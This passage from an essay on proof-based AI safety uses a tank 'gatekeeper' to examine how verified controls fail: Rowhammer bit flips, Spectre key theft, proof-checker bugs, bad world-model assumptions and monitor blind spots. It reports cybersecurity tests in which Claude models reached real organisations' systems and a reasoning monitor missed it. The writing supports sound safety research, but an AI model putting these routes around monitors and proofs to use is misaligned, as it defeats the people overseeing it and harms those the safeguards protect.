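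Bognar and colleagues had found the mismatches by hand. Busi and colleagues automated the search with a tool called ALVIE, which runs many sequences of actions on a simulator built from the actual Sancus design and constructs a model from what it observes. It then checks whether an attacker could distinguish an enclave holding the secret 0 from one holding the secret 1. ALVIE rediscovered six of the seven known mismatches and confirmed that the patches for those six worked. It missed the seventh only because it could not yet create several enclaves. When ALVIE finds no leak, it gives a statistical guarantee. At the settings used, there is at least a 96% chance (0.99⁴) that the check's probability of error is at most 4%. The guarantee covers only the attackers and enclave programs that the user has described.

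The last two mismatches in the table came from this search. An attacker who can interrupt an enclave can find out whether a reset came before or after the interrupt, and so which branch of its code the enclave took. If the processor raised an exception instead, as it does in the model, some enclaves would leak more, because even an attacker without interrupts could see when the forbidden access happened. But the theorem would apply again, because it only compares attackers who can use interrupts with attackers who can't. Busi and colleagues also discuss a more conservative fix, in which the processor ignores forbidden accesses where possible. This would prevent the attacks but require a new proof. The case supports Murray and van Oorschot's worry that changes made for a proof may not be the ones that stop attacks.

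Later in 2024, *Exceptions Prove the Rule*, by Busi, Degano and colleagues, showed that the Sancus theorem was false even for its own model. In that model, an exception waits for the offending instruction to finish and then cancels any waiting interrupt. Suppose an enclave's code has two branches, and each takes six cycles and ends in a forbidden write. The first branch runs instructions of 1, 1 and 4 cycles, and the second runs a single six-cycle instruction. Without interrupts, an attacker sees the same exception at the same time in both cases. But if an interrupt arrives during the first cycle, the first branch responds to it, while in the second the exception cancels it, so the attacker can tell which branch ran. The fix is to start the exception a fixed time after the offending instruction begins.

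The original proof was on paper, and its definitions alone took up about 35 pages. This kind of error is much less likely in a machine-checked proof such as seL4's. The mismatches with the hardware could have occurred with either kind of proof.

### Rowhammer

In Sancus, the hardware differed from a model of one particular processor. Rowhammer breaks an assumption about memory that almost all proofs about software rely on.

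A computer's main memory usually stores each bit in a cell, as electric charge in a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the memory has to refresh every cell many times a second. The cells are arranged in rows, and reading one cell activates its whole row. Each activation can drain a little charge from the neighbouring rows. If a program activates a row often enough between refreshes, a cell in a neighbouring row can lose so much charge that its bit flips. Denser memory is more vulnerable because its cells are smaller and closer together.

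Write M(a) for the value stored at address a before an instruction, and M′(a) for the value afterwards. The usual model contains this rule:

If the instruction does not write to a, then M′(a) = M(a).

seL4's integrity theorem assumes that memory changes only when something writes to it, and Rowhammer breaks this rule. The kernel can deny the AI's program every right to write to the gatekeeper's memory, but the program may still be able to flip bits there without writing to them. In binary, the tank's limit of 10 is 01010. If the first bit flips, the limit becomes 11010, which is 26, and the gatekeeper will let the pump overfill the tank.

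Manufacturers have added error correction and circuits that refresh the neighbours of heavily used rows, which help but don't prevent every bit flip. In September 2025 researchers at ETH Zurich and Google reported flipping bits in all 15 modules they tested from one large manufacturer, although the modules had built-in defences and used DDR5, the current standard. A 2024 revision of the standard provides for counting each row's activations, which addresses the cause more directly, but a software update cannot add this feature to existing modules. A small gatekeeper could avoid the problem by using static memory, which holds each bit in a loop of transistors rather than as charge that leaks away.

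### Spectre

Spectre also comes from hardware behaviour that the usual models omit, but it can expose secrets rather than corrupt stored data. To save time, a processor predicts which way a branch in the program will go and starts executing the instructions on that path. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, so the registers and memory end up as if those instructions had never run, but any data they loaded may stay in the cache. Cached data is faster to access, so another program may be able to work out from timing which data the discarded instructions loaded, and that may depend on a secret.

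Murray and van Oorschot give a two-line example in which a program reads an array element only after checking that its position lies within the array. Using a cache model that omits speculative execution, someone could prove that this code affects only the parts of the cache that can hold the program's own variables. The claim is false on many real processors, which may predict that the check will succeed and load something from beyond the end of the array. The proof would wrongly assume that an instruction leaves no observable trace if, according to the instruction set, the program never executes it.

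The tank's gatekeeper also acts only after a check, but Spectre cannot make it approve a bad command. The processor may start preparing the approval early, but it sends nothing to the pump until the check is complete. Spectre could, however, expose a secret such as a signing key. If the pump accepts any command with a valid signature, an AI that learned the key could sign its own commands.

Processor makers and operating-system developers have responded with hardware changes, updates to the processors' internal code, and instructions that stop or reset the guessing at sensitive points. Researchers were still finding ways around these defences in 2025. In May, a team at ETH Zurich showed that recent Intel processors did not fully separate the guesses of programs with different privileges, and Intel issued an update. In September, researchers at ETH Zurich reported that many AMD and some older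 Intel processors could leak data from a cloud server's software to its customers' virtual machines, and Linux developers patched the leak. These fixes deal with known leaks. Proving that a processor satisfies a leakage contract rules out a whole class of leaks, but this has been done only for small processors so far.

### Faults in the tools that check proofs

A fault in a verification tool can be worse than a fault in the program, because it can make people believe in a proof that does not exist. Fonseca and colleagues found that IronFleet's build tool could accept any program, including one that asserted something false. The tool read the verifier's first message but ignored a later one reporting that the prover, the component that searches for proofs, had crashed, so it treated the program as verified and built it.

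They discovered this because the copy of the prover supplied with IronFleet crashed. Someone had packaged a 64-bit program with 32-bit libraries. In a separate bug, interrupting the verifier on Linux or macOS made it report that it had found no errors. All three mistakes were in the tooling around the reasoning, not the reasoning itself.

A simple precaution is to give the tools a false statement and check that they reject it. The gatekeeper's developers could ask for a proof that the tank's level never exceeds 9 m, which is false because the rule allows 10 m. Fonseca and colleagues included such checks in their test set.

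Proof kernels are much smaller than these tools, but they have had errors too. In 2020 researchers working on Coq, the proof assistant used for the light switch, estimated an average of about one critical bug a year. People rarely exploit such a bug by accident. The risk is greater when an untrusted AI writes the proofs, because it might find a kernel bug and use it to get a false theorem accepted. Fonseca and colleagues likewise note that the correctness of verification tools matters more if the programmer is an adversary. A second, independent checker, like the one suggested for Cohn's proofs, would make a kernel bug much harder to exploit.

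Donaldson (2026), who moved from formal methods research to random testing, or fuzzing, describes using it to find faults in verification tools as well as compilers. Donaldson also discusses tools that reject correct programs. Verifiers that rely on automatic solvers may stop accepting a proof after someone renames a variable or reorders some statements. Engineers at Amazon reported that this delayed releases of a verified program that controls what users may access. Such failures cause delays, but they do not let an unproved program through.

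### Where the faults were

The table counts the faults in three of these cases by location. Fonseca and colleagues assign Verdi's stack overflow to the shim layer, but here it is listed under proved code because it occurred in a function generated from proved code. The Sancus column includes the nine mismatches and the error in the theorem.

| Location | Three distributed systems | CompCert | Sancus | Total |
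|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Unproved code at the interface | 10 | 6 | 0 | 16 |
| Hardware differs from its model | 0 | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Proved code or the proof itself | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 16 | 8 | 10 | 34 |

Rowhammer, Spectre and the processor state missing from seL4's model would all go in the hardware row. Van Bulck counts more than 16 mismatches and omissions in Sancus and VRASED together, so including VRASED, which is not in the table, would add several more.

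These numbers depend heavily on where people looked. Fonseca and colleagues excluded the hardware, the operating system and the core of the verifier from their study, so their count of zero for hardware is not evidence that the hardware was sound. The Sancus studies compared a processor with its model and naturally found differences between the two. The low count for proved code is more informative, because two teams searched that code hard. One spent eight months on the distributed protocols, and the other used Csmith to test the stages of compilation that CompCert's proof covers.

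Most of these systems were also research prototypes, with few users to find faults and little for attackers to gain by breaking them. Wider use would probably reveal more faults, perhaps in different places. The tally also doesn't reflect how serious each fault was. Verdi crashed on large messages because a buffer was too small, and its developers fixed that by enlarging it. Rowhammer, by contrast, undermines every theorem about data stored on a vulnerable machine.

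## What must the gatekeeper assume about the world outside the computer?

Suppose none of these faults remained. The tank's gatekeeper has a proof that runs from its policy down to the chip's gates, a second checker has confirmed that proof, and the gatekeeper's memory never loses a bit. Its only information about the tank is still a gauge reading. If the gauge reads 0.3 m low, then m(t) = h(t) − 0.3, and the test m(t) + 0.2u(t) ≤ 10 allows a true level of up to 10.3 m. Every theorem about the gatekeeper remains true, because each has A2, "the sensor reads true", as a condition.

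The flood would be worse than calculated, because once water runs over the rim at 10 m, the reading stays at 9.7 m and the gatekeeper keeps approving full power, as it would with a stuck gauge.

### What the tank's model takes for granted

A refinement proof connects one description to another. The world model describes water, pipes and people, so there is no lower description to check it against, only the things themselves. Even for a tank, it contains at least seven kinds of assumption:

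| Kind | What the theorem takes for granted | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | The gauge shows the true level | It reads 0.3 m low |
| Actuators | The pump stops when the gatekeeper blocks a command | A switch jams and the pump runs on |
| Physical laws and parameters | A second at full power adds at most 0.2 m | Someone fits a stronger pump that adds 0.25 m |
| Timing | The reading is current | It arrives a second late |
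| Other routes | Water enters only through the pump | A neighbouring tank drains into this one |
| Human behaviour | Nobody fills the tank by hand or overrides the gatekeeper | An operator in a hurry does one or the other |
| Installation | The gauge and the pump belong to the same tank | An electrician swaps the cables of two gauges |

Some of these assumptions are easy to overlook because they can fail even when the equipment works perfectly. For example, if the reading is one second old, the gauge can show 9.8 m when the level has already reached 10 m, and the gatekeeper will approve another 0.2 m.

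The physical parameters a model relies on can change even if no one changes the model. In a discussion of Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI*, a 2024 list of proposed projects, Steve Omohundro gave the example of steel beams. Mechanical engineers have good models of how steel bends, but those models fail if someone has tampered with the beams at the factory.

Even successful proofs often make assumptions about people. The 2015 proof for ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of collisions, assumed that aircraft respond correctly to its advice and have no mechanical faults.

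Andrew Dickson, a critic of proof-based AI safety, often raises the problem of installation. He asks how anyone can tell that a proof applies to a particular machine, and that the machine has no hidden changes or manufacturing defects. He concludes that such proofs would need continual physical inspections. Nora Ammann, who helped write the guaranteed safe AI proposal, answers that cryptography can tie a proof to a particular system, provided that the hardware resists tampering. That would work for the gatekeeper's software, but a cryptographic signature can't show which tank the gauge's cable leads to, so someone has to trace the cable.

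### Allowing for everything that might happen

The main technical answer is to make the world model deliberately imprecise. When the gauge shows m and the AI sends command u, the model gives a set F(m, u) of all the levels that might come next, rather than a single prediction. The gatekeeper passes the command only if every level in the set is safe. Such a model over-approximates the tank, and it is sound if the real next level is always in the set.

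Suppose the gauge can be wrong by up to 0.3 m in either direction. The new rule passes u only if m + 0.3 + 0.2u ≤ 10. The true level h is at most m + 0.3, so h + 0.2u ≤ 10 and the tank can't overflow, even with the faulty gauge. Now suppose also that the pump may add up to 0.25 m a second and that the reading may be a second old. The level could have risen by 0.25 m since the reading, so the rule becomes:

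m + 0.3 + 0.25 + 0.25u ≤ 10

Under Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of guaranteed safe AI, the world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and should over-approximate those effects where feasible. Ammann distinguishes accuracy from exactness. A model that gives a temperature only as "below 50" can be perfectly accurate without being exact, and a safety proof needs accuracy rather than exactness.

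Because of these allowances, the gatekeeper also blocks some safe actions. If the gauge is right, the reading is current and the pump adds only 0.2 m, full power is safe up to 9.8 m, but the new rule blocks it above 9.2 m. Above 9.45 m the rule blocks every command, so more than 5% of the tank stays empty. Engineers usually treat the size of the allowances as a decision about safety margins.

The sets can also grow too large to be useful. Omohundro gives the example of x − x, where x is between 0 and 1. The answer is always 0, but a simple method that treats the two x's as unrelated gives a range from −1 to 1. Better methods track such connections or split the range into small pieces. Another participant in the discussion objected that the ranges for a large language model would become so wide that they were uninformative. Omohundro replied that you only need to bound the program or plan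 the model proposes, which must come with a proof, and not the model itself. The objector thought AI restricted in this way would be hopelessly uncompetitive.

Time has the same effect in the tank. If the gauge stopped reporting, the highest possible level would rise by 0.25 m with every second of full power, and after 40 seconds every level would be possible under the model. A fresh reading each second prevents this, which is one reason Ammann is not very worried about guarantees that last only a short time.

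Human behaviour is harder to bound. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of it that is both understandable and highly accurate, so they propose modelling each person as a set of possible behaviours and proving safety for all of them. Suppose the tank's model allows an operator with a hose to add water at any moment. No rule for the gatekeeper can then keep the level below 10 m, because the operator can add water even when the gatekeeper blocks everything. The attempted proof rightly fails, and the engineers would have to change the tank rather than the software, for example by adding a lid or a large enough drain.

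Whether an over-approximation is sound depends on facts about the world. The assumption that the gauge is never wrong by more than 0.3 m rests on the calibration of similar gauges, and a gauge with a stuck float can be wrong by much more. Allowing for any error at all would make the model sound, but then the gatekeeper would never let the pump run. The engineers therefore have to assume some limit on the error, and any limit they choose could turn out to be false.

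Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0, which has no model, to level 5, which needs none because the specification holds in every possible world. A level 4 model is proven to be a sound abstraction of the basic laws of physics. They suggest mixing levels, with strict models for the engineered parts and looser ones for people. Even a level 4 model would not establish whether the tank's gauge works, because a working gauge and a stuck one both obey the laws of physics.

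### Checking the model while the system runs

If nobody can prove in advance that the model fits, a second program, called a monitor, can watch for signs that it doesn't. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* describes ModelPlex, a method that derives monitors from a verified model, along with proofs that they are correct. An older design called Simplex only guards against bad decisions by the controller, while a ModelPlex monitor also checks that the physical surroundings behave as the model allows.

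At each step the monitor compares the state before with the state after and asks whether any run of the model could lead from one to the other. Mitsch and Platzer extend the method to imprecise measurements in *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018). For the tank's original model, after a command that the gatekeeper has passed, the check is:

m(t + 1) − m(t) ≤ 0.2u(t)

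After a blocked command, the right-hand side is 0. If the reading rises while the pump is off, water is coming in some other way and A4 is false. If it rises by 0.25 m in a second, the pump is stronger than the model allows.

However, this monitor would miss the gauge that reads 0.3 m low. A constant error cancels out when one reading is subtracted from the next, so every rise looks normal. When the water reaches the rim, the reading stops at 9.7 m with the pump still running, but the monitor allows that too, because it checks only that the level doesn't rise too fast. A monitor using a stricter model, in which full power always adds at least 0.15 m and nobody draws water off, would raise the alarm once the flood had begun. A vague model therefore has a second drawback, which is that allowing more behaviour makes the proof safer but means a monitor detects problems less often.

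A better precaution is a second gauge of a different type. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) lists trustworthy sensors as an open problem and suggests checking several sensors against each other. If two gauges are each supposed to be accurate to 0.05 m and their readings differ by more than 0.1 m, at least one is faulty. The comparison won't reveal an error that both gauges share, for example if a technician calibrated them from the same wrong mark.

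When a monitor raises an alarm, something safe has to take over. For this tank, turning off the pump is enough. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that nobody can simply switch off the controller of a moving car, so they call for a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state. In a version Ammann describes, the gatekeeper only has to keep the system where the backup could still bring it to safety, and doesn't have to judge the AI's long-term plans.

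The limit has to allow for the pump's stopping time, as with the slow inlet valve in Alshiekh and colleagues' tank. If the pump takes three seconds to stop and can add 0.6 m in that time, the gatekeeper passes any command that will leave the level at or below 9.4 m and blocks the rest. The proof only has to cover the next step or two.

The rescue works only if the backup doesn't rely on the assumption that failed. A backup that used the same faulty gauge would switch the pump off too late. The old float switch that cuts the power at 9.95 m doesn't use the gauge, so it would stop the original pump in time.

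Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the program-testing tool Hypothesis, thinks monitoring is an excellent idea but says it would be pointless if anyone believed the guarantee. This is a fair complaint about the word "guaranteed". But the theorem holds only under certain conditions, and monitors can check some of them, though not all, as the faulty gauge shows.

### Tests that were not sealed off

False beliefs about a system's surroundings can defeat ordinary safeguards as well as proofs. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, describes four incidents during cybersecurity exercises that tested its Claude models. An outside partner had built the exercises, and nobody had formally proved anything about them. Each model was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the test machines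 connected, and the models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

Other decisions also depended on the belief that the machines were sealed off. The models ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic builds into its released products, which is normal for such tests and reasonable if the machines are isolated. The single mistake about isolation gave the models a way out and made the missing safeguards matter. Anthropic thinks the incidents would not have happened if the machines had been isolated as intended.

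There was plenty of evidence that the internet was real, but the models tended to dismiss or misread it. Anthropic first reported that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation, but later decided that it should not have made such strong claims based only on the models' statements. The people running the tests were certainly mistaken about the internet connection, but it is less clear what the models "believed".

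Anthropic later tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. The kind that reads a model's written reasoning would have missed the most serious case, because it accepted the model's many statements that the environment was simulated. Other monitors did better. A gatekeeper's monitor could fail in the same way if it relied on the AI for evidence about the world, for example by taking the water level from the AI's reports. A more direct check would have been a small program on each test machine that tried to contact an outside address and stopped the test if it got an answer.

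It was also hard to find out how often the assumption had failed. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Tegmark and Omohundro made the boldest claim for world models, writing in 2023 that people can precisely model physical, digital and social systems as formal systems. They describe a future in which drones and DNA synthesis machines, which make DNA to order, would not operate without a proof of safety.

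They also argue that every safe system must have such a proof. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that a statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. If a safety property has no proof, they reason, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful AI may find it. But the violation might occur only in a model that satisfies the axioms and doesn't resemble the real world. The theorem also doesn't help show that the axioms are true of the real system.

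In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objected that a world model only moves the problem, since someone must still show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would prefer that researchers spend the time listing the threats directly and asking why each would or wouldn't be a problem.

Dickson objects that nobody has ever produced a proof of this kind for a machine operating in the physical world. Formal checks on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 ruled out failures caused by bugs in the code, but did not cover a broken transistor or the landing itself. According to one analysis Dickson cites, software and programming faults make up only about a fifth of the risk to a Mars mission.

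Ammann defends the method for a much narrower range of uses than Tegmark and Omohundro claimed. It suits fields with solid science and little chaos, such as electricity grids and supply chains, and Ammann does not recommend it for chatbots. In those fields, Ammann argues, a rough model can be enough. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, and the robot later beat many human players. This is better evidence that simple models can be useful than that they can be sound, because nobody had proved a limit on the springs' error. Ammann proposes adding a monitor to deal with this problem.

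Ammann and Omohundro have the stronger argument about the tank. Its starting state is one number, which the gauge updates every second, so Dickson's doubt that anyone can collect enough data about the starting state of most systems doesn't apply here. Omohundro also observes that conservation laws can limit a system's behaviour indefinitely without simulation. If the pump draws from a closed cistern, and the cistern and the tank together never contain more water than the tank can hold, the tank can't overflow, whatever the AI, the gauge and the pump do. This argument assumes only that water is conserved and that none flows in from elsewhere.

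A power grid is far bigger, but engineers understand its physics well, and the habits of millions of customers average out. Grid operators already over-approximate in one respect, by planning for the loss of any single line or generator. A gatekeeper could turn that practice into a theorem, though the theorem would still assume that the lines can carry their rated current on a hot day and that failures outside the plan don't happen together. Dickson accepts that formal methods will make cars and drones safer without proving that they never crash. A grid theorem would likewise make the grid safer without proving that it never fails. In cases like this, the two sides disagree more about whether to call the result a guarantee than about the engineering.

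A mechanical lock should be one of the easier physical objects to model, and Ben Goldhaber and Omohundro proposed designing one that is provably impossible to pick. Hatfield-Dodds bet $10,000 against Goldhaber's $1,000 that nobody would produce a verified design and at least three working copies by the end of 2026. Goldhaber has since put the chance of success below 10%, because no suitable project had started. Participants in the discussion of the bet also could not easily specify what "picking" covers, and one asked whether it includes an electronic key that senses and adjusts its own shape.

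The world outside one computer also includes other people's computers. A gatekeeper can prove that a software agent sends only well-formed requests, but one of those requests may still trigger an unknown bug in someone else's server. To rule that out, the world model would need to describe every server the agent might reach, including its bugs. The only simple over-approximation is to assume that any request might do anything, and a gatekeeper with that model would have to block all the agent's requests to other computers.

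The critics' strongest objections concern biology. Dickson asks what it would take to prove that a new virus is harmless to people, and thinks a precise prediction would require a physical simulation of the virus and a whole human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a specially simplified cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A detailed map of one-millionth of a human brain, finished in 2024, took up 1.4 petabytes. Hatfield-Dodds thinks the proposal for DNA machines would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

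An AI could be dangerous even if the world is too complex for a gatekeeper to model. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the world must be predictable enough to model if an AI can reliably carry out the complicated plans in the most worrying scenarios. But an attacker has to predict the results of only one plan, and can choose a predictable one, while the gatekeeper's model has to cover every plan the AI might propose, including those whose results nobody can foresee.

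More specifically, Ammann argues that a proof does not need a simulated body. To show that a virus can't infect people, one could compare each protein it makes with each protein on the surface of human cells, and check that no pair would let it in. Each comparison involves a patch of membrane only about 100 nanometres in radius. This check is an over-approximation, and Ammann acknowledges that it would also block some useful gene therapies and that the wider defence system it belongs to is beyond present abilities. It also covers only infection, while Dalrymple and colleagues' own specification for DNA screening includes toxic substances, which can hurt people without infecting them.

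Omohundro's more modest proposal needs no biology in the gatekeeper. A safety board would approve sequences and sign them cryptographically, and the machine would make only those with a valid signature. Engineers could plausibly prove that a machine does this, if they could also make it resist tampering. The proof would cover only the signature check, so the board would still have to judge the biology, and its members could make mistakes. Researchers who needed a new sequence would have to wait for approval. Hatfield-Dodds sets this difficulty as an exercise, asking for a world model and a specification for a biology laboratory that block the dangerous experiments without blocking the research meant to prevent them.

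## How likely is a proved gatekeeper to fail, and how does an adversary change the answer?

Nobody can be certain that every assumption about the tank and its gatekeeper is true. The gauge may be miscalibrated, the compiler may have a bug, and the list of assumptions may leave out a pipe. A theorem that rests on uncertain assumptions can still give an upper bound on the probability of an overflow, as long as someone can estimate how likely such errors are.

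### Adding up the doubts

Suppose the theorem depends on assumptions A1 to An. If all of them hold, the tank can't overflow, so an overflow means that at least one is false. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. Some theorems also allow a small chance of failure, ε, even when every assumption holds, as with the shields that accept any action below a chosen risk. Together these give

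P(failure) ≤ ε + P(A1 is false) + … + P(An is false)

The sum is an upper bound on the risk even if the assumptions aren't independent. If one electrician's mistake could make three of them false at once, the sum counts the probability of that mistake three times and overstates the risk.

For the tank, ε is 0. With ten assumptions, each with a 0.001 chance of being false, the bound is 1%. Giving each assumption so low a chance of being false already takes a lot of confidence, since it means being wrong only once in a thousand such judgements.

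Some of these doubts grow with time and others don't. A compiler bug is either in the gatekeeper on the day of installation or it isn't, but a gauge can break at any moment. Write q₁, q₂ and so on for the chances that the fixed assumptions are false, and λ₁, λ₂ and so on for the hourly rates at which pieces of equipment fail. If ε covers the whole period, the bound over t hours is

P(failure within t hours) ≤ ε + (q₁ + q₂ + …) + (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)t

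A gauge that fails once in a million hours on average adds about 0.9% for each year of use.

Aviation is much stricter. Under *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for aircraft makers from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), any failure condition that could kill several people must have an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour. Over ten years of continuous running, that rate comes to about 0.009%, so the ten fixed doubts about the tank exceed it more than a hundredfold. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even this rate leaves about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. An aircraft also has many critical systems, each with its own chance of failing.

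### When the argument itself may be wrong

The sum counts every false assumption as if it caused a flood, so it often overestimates the risk. For example, a gauge that reads 0.3 m too high makes A2 false, but it only makes the gatekeeper stop the pump early.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, separate the chance that an argument is wrong from the chance of harm if it is. They were interested in catastrophes to which scientists assign tiny probabilities, such as an asteroid impact or a particle collider destroying the Earth. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. Then

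P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

A safety report usually gives only P(X | A), the probability of harm if its argument is sound. Suppose that probability is 10⁻⁹, the argument has a 10⁻³ chance of being wrong, and the probability of harm if it is wrong is 10⁻². The total risk is then about 10⁻⁵, ten thousand times the reported figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, so reducing the calculated risk from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹² would make no practical difference. Ord and colleagues' example uses 10⁻³ for the probability of harm if the argument is wrong, which gives a total of just over one in a million. Setting P(X | not A) to 1, its worst value, in the formula gives the sum bound.

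Ord and colleagues argue that when the calculated risk is one in a billion, doubt about the argument behind it suggests a higher risk, because practically any other value is higher. They agree that, in general, such doubt could just as easily mean that the risk is lower than calculated.

Ord and colleagues also tried to estimate how often arguments fail. One analysis of medical journals suggested that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Hospital staff get between 1% and 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on the arithmetic. From these figures, Ord and colleagues judge that a 10⁻³ chance of a mistake in each simple calculation is not unreasonable.

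They divide the soundness of an argument into three parts: whether the background theory is adequate (T), whether the model built from it is adequate (M), and whether the calculations are correct (C):

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

A proof assistant reduces only the risk that the proof is wrong. Suppose the physics of the tank is adequate with probability 0.9999, the model of this particular tank is adequate with probability 0.99, and a proof on paper is correct with probability 0.99. The chance that at least one of the three is wrong is then about 2%. Checking the proof by machine could make the last probability almost exactly 1, but the overall risk would only fall to about 1%, because the model could still be wrong, for example if someone has fitted a stronger pump.

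Some doubt will always remain, but a second argument can reduce it if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. For example, the closed cistern never holds enough water to flood the tank, and this argument doesn't depend on the gauge or the gatekeeper.

### Why testing can't fill the gap

Running the gatekeeper and counting its failures would be simpler, but it would take too long to confirm a very low failure rate. If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that it survives T hours is e^(−λT). When λ is 10⁻⁹, the chance of surviving three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, is roughly 5%. Engineers would therefore need about that many failure-free hours to be 95% confident that λ is below 10⁻⁹. One billion failure-free hours would give only 63% confidence.

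In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to observe a failure in a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for about ten billion hours, on average, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running in parallel, the average wait for the first failure would be 114 years.

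Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't help enough. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program's chance of failure on each input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last would take 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures appear first, and the rest cause failures much more rarely. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

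Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for a system that makes decisions slowly in use but that testers can run quickly. The tank's gatekeeper comes close to this, because it decides only once a second. At that pace, a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour means one wrong decision in 3.6 trillion. A computer that simulated a million typical decisions a second could get through three times that many in about four months.

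Nearly two decades after Butler and Finelli, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible. But the test equipment, or the program that decides whether each answer was right, could itself be wrong. Simulating the tank also requires a model of it, so the simulation assumes A2, A3 and A4, just as the proof does.

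### The probability of perfection

Unlike a test, which produces evidence about how often something fails, a proof produces evidence that it never fails. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) gives a way to use that kind of evidence to calculate risk.

Their work grew out of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, which has two separate systems that can each shut down the reactor alone. The main one runs about 100,000 lines of code, far too many for anyone to claim they contain no faults. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler.

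Call the complicated system channel A and the simple one channel B. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand, meaning an occasion when the reactor has to shut down. Let p_B be the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The reactor is in danger only if both channels fail. Assume pessimistically that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. Then the station fails on a demand only if A fails on it and B is imperfect. Whether B is imperfect is a fixed fact about its design and reveals nothing about whether A will fail this time, so the probabilities multiply:

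P(system fails on a demand) ≤ p_A × p_B

With two ordinary channels this multiplication would be a mistake, because both tend to fail on the same difficult cases.

The result requires that a perfect channel never fail on any demand, and that perfection be a property of the whole channel that doesn't vary from one demand to the next. The formula also treats p_A and p_B as known, but an assessor has to estimate both, and the estimates may not be independent. If A fails in testing, for example, the assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements and built the same misunderstanding into B.

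Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for causes that would defeat both channels. With P_A and P_B as the assessor's estimates, the bound becomes approximately C + P_A × P_B. They suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, 10⁻³ for P_A and 10⁻² for P_B, which gives 2 × 10⁻⁵. Better channels could at most halve this bound if C stays at 10⁻⁵, the lowest value that guidance for Britain's civil nuclear industry recommends claiming for common causes. Even if P_A and P_B were both 10⁻⁴, making their product 10⁻⁸, the total would still be about 10⁻⁵.

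Littlewood and Povyakalo's *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand* gives a rule that does not assume the estimates are independent. The assessor multiplies the claimed bounds and adds the doubts about them. An assessor who is 95% sure that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% sure that p_B is below 10⁻⁴ can be at least 85% sure that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸.

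Littlewood and Rushby extend the method to a monitor that watches another system continuously, which is closer to a gatekeeper. Suppose that once in every 1,000 hours the AI sends a command that would overfill the tank, and that the gatekeeper has a 0.001 chance of being imperfect. The tank then overflows at most once in a million hours on average. Failures in anything the AI and the gatekeeper share, such as the gauge, add to that rate.

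A valid proof is strong evidence that a gatekeeper is perfect, but it doesn't guarantee it, because the specification may be wrong. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast. The monitor worked exactly as specified and triggered a reset, which blanked the main cockpit displays while the pilots were struggling to recover.

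The method's weak point is the estimate of P_B. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible, but acknowledge that nobody has experience of estimating such a probability. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody collects data on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. The tally of 34 faults in verified systems doesn't fill this gap, because it leaves out the proofs that held up.

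Some experienced practitioners go further and reject probabilities for design faults as a waste of effort and a temptation to self-delusion. Littlewood and Strigini reply that these practitioners also want better methods, and that "better" has to mean something like fewer accidents. They seem to be right, but a P_B of 10⁻³ is still an expert's opinion. It is more useful for identifying which doubt matters most than for promising a particular level of safety.

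### Faults that someone is looking for

All of these calculations treat failures as random. That is reasonable for a broken gauge, but not for an AI trying to flood the floor, because the AI would choose the worst command it could find.

Suppose only one of the 2⁶⁴ possible 64-bit commands triggers a flaw in the gatekeeper. If commands arrived at random, one per second, the flaw would take about 585 billion years to appear, on average. An AI that had read the gatekeeper's code could send that command in the first second. In Ord and colleagues' formula, P(X | not A) moves towards 1, because the attacker looks for the false assumption and uses it to cause harm.

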